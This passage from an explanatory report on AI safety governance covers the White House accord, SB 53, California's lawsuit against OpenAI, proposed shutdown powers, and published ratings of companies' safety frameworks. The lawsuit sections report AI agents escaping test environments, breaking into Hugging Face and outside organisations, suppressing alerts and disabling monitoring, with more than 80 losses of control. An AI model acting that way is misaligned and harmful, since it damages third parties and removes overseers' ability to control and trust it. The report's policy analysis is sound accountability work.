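The companies' model for the new body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that FINRA works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. The AI body would have no such overseer. Brokers also generally have to join FINRA to do business with the public, whereas an AI company could leave the new body when a rule became inconvenient. The founding documents should therefore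 show whether the body can fine or suspend a member, whether it publishes its decisions, and what a company loses by leaving.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on advanced AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

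1. Internal controls on what its models can do and how they behave, during training and deployment.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and problems get fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal requirement, penalty or supervising agency, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also doesn't name the auditors or set standards for what they must test, so a company could hire a friendly auditor for a week and claim to have complied.

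AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that every signatory already had all four layers and that the accord demanded less than the companies had publicly called for that month. The first claim seems overstated, because there is no public sign that xAI had a board committee independent of Elon Musk, but the second is fair. The accord may still have had some effect, since OpenAI cites it as a reason for its pilot with outside assessors, although the pilot gives them much less than the employee-like access Altman had promised.

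The government's conflicting aims make enforcement uncertain. According to Austin, Trump had earlier threatened the companies with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI development. The morning after the signing, the FTC's chairman revealed that the agency was investigating several of the signatories. The investigation could lead to penalties for unsafe conduct, but it has produced no public finding. The administration might also object if a company paused for too long.

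Austin also points out that the companies consider competition law the biggest obstacle to cooperating on safety, because rivals who agree to slow down may look like a cartel. Under the accord, the companies will meet regularly to develop safety standards. This arrangement looks like informal permission to cooperate, but it doesn't protect them if the government changes its mind.

The Paris call for AI safety and security, announced in November, has wider international support but some of the same weaknesses. Six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed it. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would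 enforce the commitments.

### Laws with penalties

A law differs from all of these because the company can't withdraw from it and a public authority can take the company to court or fine it.

| Law | Start | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
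| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois has an audit law, SB 315. With any audit law, it is best to check who chooses the auditor and what happens after a bad report before looking at the size of the fine.

OpenAI's annual revenue had reportedly reached $40 billion by August 2026. For a company of that size, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion under the European rules, compared with $1 million, or about 13 minutes of revenue, for a single violation of SB 53. Repeated violations could raise the American figures, and a lawsuit also brings legal costs and forces a company to hand over documents, but a single SB 53 fine would hardly affect a decision to release a profitable model.

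Under SB 53, a large developer can face a penalty for failing to follow its own published framework, as well as for failing to publish one, making false statements about its risks or not reporting a serious incident. A promise in that framework is therefore legally enforceable for as long as it stays there. This gives companies a reason to put their strictest promises elsewhere, as OpenAI does with its duty to halt development of a Critical model. Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties.

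So far, no company is publicly known to have been penalized under SB 53 or fined under the EU's rules for general-purpose models. New York cannot enforce the RAISE Act until January.

#### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. It argued that OpenAI's framework required protections against misbehaviour by such a model and that the company hadn't put them in place. OpenAI disagreed, saying the extra protections were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one couldn't.

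The dispute is about how to read an ambiguous passage that OpenAI wrote. No public finding appears to have settled it, so we can't say that OpenAI broke the law or that the state cleared the company. A similar complaint now would probably have to rely on the Frontier Governance Framework, which covers internal use only "in some cases".

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. His office alleges in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

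The two claims reported in the press rest on laws that are not specific to AI. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that harms a community or a large number of people. The state argues that OpenAI's statements about safe testing were deceptive, so the company's public promises are part of the evidence against it. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta also claims OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped the test environment.

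The number most often repeated from the lawsuit, 80, refers to reported losses of control, not confirmed cyberattacks. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint says that OpenAI itself told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. The named defendants are the commercial company and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that is supposed to oversee it. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of misleading statements or the number of people who received them.

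The other remedies could hurt OpenAI more. The state wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force it to introduce monitoring systems and secure test environments. Such an order would be harder to ignore than a voluntary framework, because disobeying a court can bring further penalties.

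OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). His reply has some force, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside organisations during tests. But if several companies were careless, that is a reason to investigate the others too, and his reply doesn't address the claim that OpenAI misled people.

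In the lawsuit, Bonta also cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If such disclosures mainly produce evidence for lawsuits, companies will publish less. Courts and regulators could reduce this problem by lowering penalties for companies that disclose problems promptly and raising them for those that conceal problems.

### The recommendations of 18 November

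Two days after the lawsuit, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released proposals from a panel of four experts. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists the main ones:

- The state would license auditors and could revoke a licence if an auditor lacked independence or expertise.
- It would consider assigning auditors itself, so that companies no longer hired their own.
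- It could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system.
- Companies would have to show that they can shut their models down, and report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.
- The state could limit the use of AI to design new AI, and companies would disclose how much computing power they use for it.

Random Lengths News adds that the panel wants independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, against baseline standards set by the state.

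If auditors were licensed and the state assigned them to companies, they would depend less on companies inviting them back. But the state would need enough technical staff to tell good auditors from bad ones, and those people are scarce and expensive.

Duties to test and monitor probably matter more than a shorter reporting period, because a company can't report a problem until it notices it. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, one day after concluding that its agents were probably responsible. The attack had ended a week earlier, but a 48-hour limit that started at discovery would not have made the announcement any sooner. The shutdown power also depends on detection.

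News coverage often runs together what is law, what is only alleged and what somebody has proposed. In early December 2026, the position in California was as follows:

| Matter | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI accepts this |
| OpenAI misled the public and ignored warnings | Allegation; no court has ruled |
| SB 53's duties to publish and follow a framework | Law |
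| A framework for independent verification organisations (SB 813) and a registry of AI auditors (AB 1405) | Law; state agencies are putting both into effect |
| Auditor licences that the state can revoke, and state assignment | Proposal |
| Emergency shutdown orders and 48-hour reporting | Proposal |

The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with the legislature on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Lawmakers could introduce bills as early as 7 December, but the final wording may differ considerably from the panel's.

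### What companies ask for and what they accept

Anthropic welcomed the panel's report, and several AI companies say they want regulation. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared proposals from five of them in November. The right-hand column below compares those proposals with the companies' own commitments.

| Company | What it asks of governments | What it accepts for itself |
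|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An agency that can test models and block dangerous releases; random assignment of assessors | A duty to delay only in limited situations; reviewers it selects with the trust's approval |
| OpenAI | A stronger federal testing centre, with no position on whether it could stop a release; state laws requiring independent audits | A non-profit committee that can halt a release; assessors it selects |
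| Google | An industry-funded body under government supervision, to which companies certify their own models; annual audits | The accord's outside auditor; approval by internal groups |
| Meta | No review before release; companies would share partly trained models and staff with the government | The accord's auditor and board committee; decisions by senior managers |
| Microsoft | Licences for powerful models and the data centres that train them, in a 2023 proposal | Its own framework; it did not sign the accord |

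The companies disagree most about who could stop a release. Anthropic would give a new agency that power. Google prefers certification to a general power to block releases, and under its proposal auditors would at first check mainly whether a company had followed its own process. Meta's chief executive argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could cause the United States to lose its lead. He doesn't mention outside audits in his policy statement, though he signed an accord that includes them. Microsoft's licensing proposal is the oldest of the five and may not reflect what the company would support today.

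A company that would lose customers by pausing alone can reasonably support a law that makes everyone pause, so it isn't necessarily hypocritical for a company to ask for stricter rules than it follows itself. Anthropic's position is consistent in this respect, because it dropped its pledge arguing that the whole industry needed to act.

But that argument covers only proposals that would put a company at a disadvantage if it adopted them alone. Anthropic could let an outside body choose its reviewers at random from a qualified list without giving any competitor an advantage. OpenAI could commission the independent audit that it thinks every state should require and let the auditor report on whether OpenAI follows its own framework. If a company asks for a rule that it could adopt now without a competitive disadvantage, an outsider should ask why it hasn't done so.

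Some critics suspect that the companies want rules because smaller competitors couldn't afford to comply. That suspicion is reasonable for audits and licences, which have large fixed costs. Lawmakers could address the problem by applying these requirements only to the most capable models, so that a start-up with an ordinary chatbot wouldn't need an auditor.

### The case for voluntary plans, and its limits

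Voluntary plans have some advantages over laws. Anthropic published its first policy two years before California passed SB 53, and it says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic also corrected an ambiguous threshold less than six weeks after publishing it. A legislature would have needed far longer, and its members would have depended on the companies' experts anyway. Laws based on the tests of 2023 would now require companies to run tests that their models pass easily.

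The Cato Institute adds that flexible commitments avoid overly prescriptive rules and that letting companies choose specialist auditors avoids the usual problems of government licensing. An outside audit could also help a court decide whether an accident was due to negligence or to a danger nobody understood.

The case against voluntary plans is that a company can change one just when it becomes hard to follow, and Anthropic has shown that even a company that takes safety seriously will do so. The people who bear the risk also have no vote on the change. Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. Such polls don't show which standards people would accept once they knew the drawbacks, but they make it hard to argue that the public has chosen to leave safety standards to the companies.

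The arguments for voluntary plans are strongest for technical details, such as which test to use or how to build a filter, and much weaker for basic duties that don't depend on the latest research. A law can require a company to publish its thresholds, give notice before weakening them, let in an auditor it didn't choose and report failures, while leaving its engineers free to replace a bad test right away.

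## Scoring plans: how the published ratings work and what they miss

Checking one company's plan, decision rights and assessors can take days. Several organisations have done part of this work for many companies and published the results as scores. These are quick to read but mean little to someone who doesn't know what went into them.

Raters first choose criteria, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release. They then gather evidence, score each criterion, decide how much each should count, and combine the scores into a total. Two careful raters could make different choices at every step.

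### How weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose a rater compares Northmoor AI, the invented company from earlier, with Eastvale, an invented rival. Northmoor has an excellent written plan but gives outside testers little access. Eastvale has a mediocre plan but somewhat better testing.

| | Northmoor | Eastvale |
|---|---|---|
| Written plan | 80 | 50 |
| Outside testing | 40 | 60 |
| Total if both count equally | 60 | 55 |
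| Total if testing counts twice as much | 53 | 57 |

Changing the weight given to the written plan can reverse the order of the two companies, even if neither company changes anything. Northmoor leads when the plan has more than 40% of the weight, and Eastvale leads when it has less.

The method of combining scores matters too. An average lets a strong plan make up for weak testing. A rater who thinks a company is only as safe as its weakest part could use the lower of the two scores instead, and Eastvale would then score higher, 50 to 40.

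### The main ratings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest of the main ratings. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index about twice a year. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts, mostly academics, graded the companies from A to F, each in the domains they knew best.

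The institute set no fixed weights within a domain, so each expert decided which indicators mattered most. It then averaged the experts' grades for each domain, and averaged the six domain grades to get the overall score. The ten indicators on information sharing therefore have the same total weight as the four on existential safety (preparing for extreme risks from future AI).

Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3. Another 0.04 would have made it a B-. OpenAI's 2.28 appears as a C in the scorecard and as a C+ in the report's text. A one-step difference between two companies' grades therefore doesn't mean much.

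Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models publishes a narrower rating, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which measures only how much companies disclose about their models. The December 2025 edition scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. IBM came first with 95 and the business AI company Writer came second with 72, according to the news site AIgazine.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the average score fell from the previous edition. But the raters had changed some indicators, made several harder to satisfy and added four companies, so the fall doesn't prove that any particular company became more secretive.

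SaferAI, a French non-profit, scores only the text of safety frameworks. Its study rates the twelve frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A criterion gets 0% if the framework doesn't mention it and 100% if the framework addresses it in an exemplary way. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two more reviewed the scores. They scored "we may consider" lower than "we will".

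Anthropic scored highest in SaferAI's study, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score just over 50%. Scores are low partly because of the standard, which SaferAI adapted from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power and calls aspirational. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covers an earlier round of the same ratings, and SaferAI updated them again in July 2026, so any quoted score should include its date.

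| | Future of Life Institute | Stanford CRFM | SaferAI, twelve frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safety practices in general | Public disclosure | Written safety frameworks |
| Companies | 9 | 13 | 12 |
| Criteria | 37 | 100 | 65 |
| Scorers | Panel of seven experts | University researchers | SaferAI's researchers |
| Main evidence | Public documents, news, safety tests, company survey | Reports on one model per company | The frameworks alone |
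| Highest score | Anthropic, 2.66 out of 4.3 | IBM, 95 out of 100 (reported) | Anthropic, 34% |

In a rapid academic review of company safety policies, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave Amazon 58%. It praised Amazon's physical security for data centres but took off marks because the policy didn't commit to outside audits. SaferAI later gave Amazon 18%, but percentages from different ratings can't be compared. The two raters read different documents and applied different standards, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean Amazon got worse.

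### Where the ratings agree and disagree

It is more informative to compare the order in which raters place the same companies.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, overall | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks only | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 21% |
| xAI | F | D | 16% |

Both raters rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest, and both consider even the best company far from good. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate investigations would be, because the institute's panel judged frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, though the experts did their own scoring.

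The raters disagree about whether Google DeepMind or Meta ranks higher. The institute's panel put Google DeepMind well ahead overall, by 2.01 to 1.32, while SaferAI put Meta one point ahead.

SaferAI attributes this to its decision to count only explicit commitments in each company's framework. Meta's framework described concrete scenarios in which a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and included more detailed promises about monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind's relied more on discretionary phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The institute's panel also considered things outside the framework, such as research, test results and the marking of AI-generated content.

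Meta's lead over Google DeepMind also depends on SaferAI's weights. Google DeepMind scored higher than Meta on treating risks, by 27% to 20%, but lower in the other three areas. If treating risks had 40% of the weight instead of 25%, and the other areas shared the rest equally, Google DeepMind would lead by 21.6% to 21.0%. So SaferAI's study is poor evidence that Meta has the better framework, though its criticism of Google DeepMind's wording does not depend on the weights.

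The panel preferred Google DeepMind even on frameworks alone, perhaps partly because of timing. By the time the panel graded it, Google DeepMind had extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and internal use. But Meta had also published a more detailed framework, so the experts' judgement must have affected the grades too.

Timing also affects how to read Anthropic's scores. SaferAI's 34% is for the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the pledge to pause. The panel judged the policy after Anthropic had dropped the pledge. One expert wrote that this change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the first recommendation to Anthropic is to reverse it. Anthropic still received a B-, the best framework grade of the nine companies, so the grade alone doesn't show that the company had just dropped its best-known commitment.

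### Public documents, survey answers and expert judgement

Raters depend heavily on what companies choose to tell them. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, submitted reports on their own models. The raters prepared the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. A company that writes its own report can point the raters to a document they might have missed or disclose something new. Part of the difference between two companies' scores may therefore come from how much effort each put into the process.

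The Future of Life Institute supplements public documents with a survey. In April 2026 it sent 35 questions to the nine companies, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai replied. xAI, which had replied in the past, did not. The institute publishes the answers in full but says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are true.

One question asks how much of its safety framework each company has put into practice.

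| Company | Its own answer |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Fully implemented |
| Anthropic | Substantially implemented |
| Meta | Substantially implemented |
| OpenAI | Implementation in progress |
| Z.ai | No framework published |

The survey asked companies that chose "substantially implemented" what was missing and when they expected to finish. The published answers from Anthropic and Meta don't list anything. Google DeepMind limited its answer to the safeguards required by its policy and "the risks we have detected", so safeguards against risks it hadn't detected might not exist yet.

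Of the four companies with a framework, OpenAI gives the most modest answer. It may be the furthest behind or just the most candid, and an outsider can't tell which. A scorer who took all four answers at face value would penalise OpenAI either way.

Another question is whether the company released the same version of its model that went through its final safety tests. Google DeepMind chose the answer that it had modified the model further and described all the changes in its documentation. It then explained that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro and that the model card summary did not mention them. It defended this by saying that it counts the earlier Gemini 3.0 Pro as its last new flagship and that it published a fuller report on that model. The changes may well have been harmless, but the explanation contradicts the answer Google DeepMind chose.

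The published table also repeats the answer word for word in OpenAI's column, including the references to Google's models. This is apparently an editing mistake. If the panel worked from the same table, it didn't have OpenAI's real answer.

Z.ai ticked every emergency measure on the list, including a tested ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, a practice drill in the past year and a 24-hour duty roster. It reported "10+" technical staff on its safety team. The institute lists Z.ai's "meaningful incident-response infrastructure" among the company's strengths. These claims may be true, but the only evidence readers have is Z.ai's own answers.

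Answers that make a company look worse are easier to believe. OpenAI said that outsiders finished their safety tests only after broad use of the model inside the company. It also said it had no written policy requiring it to tell the authorities if a model exceeded its limit for acceptable risk. The institute recommended that OpenAI fix both problems. That is fair, but it gives companies a reason to leave awkward questions blank next time. Raters could reduce that incentive by scoring a refusal to answer at least as harshly as a bad answer.

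Expert judgement can catch what a checklist would miss. The panel considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable as written, for instance, but marked the company down because Meta had enforced a non-disparagement agreement. Experts can also disagree about how to treat missing information. Some of the panel found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at those companies.

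The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. A C could mean that everyone gave a C, or that half the panel gave an A and the other half an F. Publishing the highest and lowest grade for each domain would show the range without naming anyone.

### Objections to the ratings, and the raters' replies

#### Text and conduct

A company can score well for promises it doesn't keep. This objection applies most to SaferAI's ratings because they are based only on frameworks. SaferAI itself notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although xAI's framework committed it to sharing test results.

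SaferAI also checks whether a commitment is present without judging its quality, so a company could earn credit for a threshold that is far too high.

SaferAI accepts that it may overrate companies that make detailed promises but follow through poorly, and underrate those that do more than they publish. It argues that companies should document all their safety practices publicly, since a framework is supposed to let outsiders hold them to account. This is a good reason to score frameworks, as long as readers don't treat the result as a score of the company's safety. The Future of Life Institute takes more account of conduct, with indicators that include serious incidents and companies' treatment of whistleblowers.

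#### Disclosure and safety

Ratings tend to favour companies that publish a lot. Stanford's index does this intentionally, but it means a company could gain points for fully describing a dangerous practice. The broader ratings have a similar problem. The institute says it is hard to tell a company that does little from one that says little. It doesn't score how well models are protected against theft, because companies rarely disclose enough.

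A company that scores badly because it is silent can usually improve its score by publishing more, so this bias is partly useful. It is less fair when secrecy protects the public, as with the details of a company's defences against hackers. The grades also do not certify how safely any particular model performs, as eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns.

#### Ratings that go out of date

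The institute stopped collecting evidence for its latest edition on 3 June 2026. The attack on Hugging Face, the training pauses, the release of OpenAI's first Critical model and the pilot with embedded assessors all came later. The panel ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its work with outside testers. If the panel scored OpenAI today, it might rate the company higher because of the embedded assessors or lower because of the attack.

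Models change even faster than policies. Stanford's December 2025 index scored OpenAI on o3, although the company had released GPT-5 that August. The institute's April 2026 survey form still listed GPT-5 as OpenAI's leading model, and OpenAI answered about GPT-5.5 instead.

Raters can't reassess every company each time it edits a document, so readers can check which version of a policy the raters used and what the company has changed since. The institute has kept 35 of its 37 indicators from the previous edition, which makes it easier to see how a company has changed between editions.

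#### The raters' own priorities

The criteria reflect what the raters care about. One of the institute's indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. Another is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. A company could have good reasons to do neither. These indicators measure agreement and cooperation with the institute more than safety, though they probably have little effect on the overall grade because they are only two of ten in one domain.

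Raters can also have ties to the companies they score. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in SaferAI's study. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) discloses that Kevin Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025. It says the scores were final by then and that a colleague reviewed his contributions. The institute says it chose experts without conflicts of interest.

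Raters can best answer a charge of bias by publishing their reasoning. SaferAI has published more than 100,000 words explaining its scores, so a sceptic can look up a criterion, read the passage SaferAI relied on and apply different weights. Nobody can do this with the institute's grades, because its experts weighted the indicators privately.

The ratings are also of little use for judging fellowships. The institute's indicator for supporting external safety research covers mentorship, funding and access to models. Its description includes nothing about whether the company can block a fellow's paper or choose the subject, so a company could improve its grade by funding a fellowship it completely controlled.

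### Have ratings changed what companies do?

The best evidence that ratings have an effect concerns disclosure. Stanford scored eight companies in both October 2023 and May 2024, and all eight improved, by an average of 19 points. AI21 Labs gained 50 points and OpenAI gained one. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2025) reports that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators during the second round. They released this information as part of the rating process, so it is reasonable to give the index some of the credit.

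The Future of Life Institute has had some success of this kind too. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies had taken part in the institute's survey for the first time. But answering a survey is much easier for a company than delaying a model. The fall in Stanford's average by December 2025 also suggests that gains in openness may not last.

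Evidence that ratings change safety plans is harder to find. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the institute's index between December 2025 and July 2026, and the panel credited it with a more detailed framework. The institute itself links the new and updated frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe, though Meta may have wanted a better grade. No company appears to have said publicly that a rating led it to change its safety plan.

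There is also evidence that low grades don't stop companies from weakening their plans. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the panel's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The Future of Life Institute publishes its index partly to create "reputational pressure", which evidently wasn't enough to keep these commitments in place. We can't know whether the companies would have retreated further without it.

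Specific criticism, like the readers' comments that led Anthropic to clarify a threshold, may work better than a grade, because a company can't tell from a C+ which sentence to rewrite. The scores and comments on individual criteria are therefore the most useful parts of these ratings.

SaferAI checked whether each framework promised to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. All twelve companies scored 0%. Any of them could become the first to make that promise by adding a sentence to its framework. If it credited SaferAI for the change, that would be a documented case of a rating changing a safety plan.
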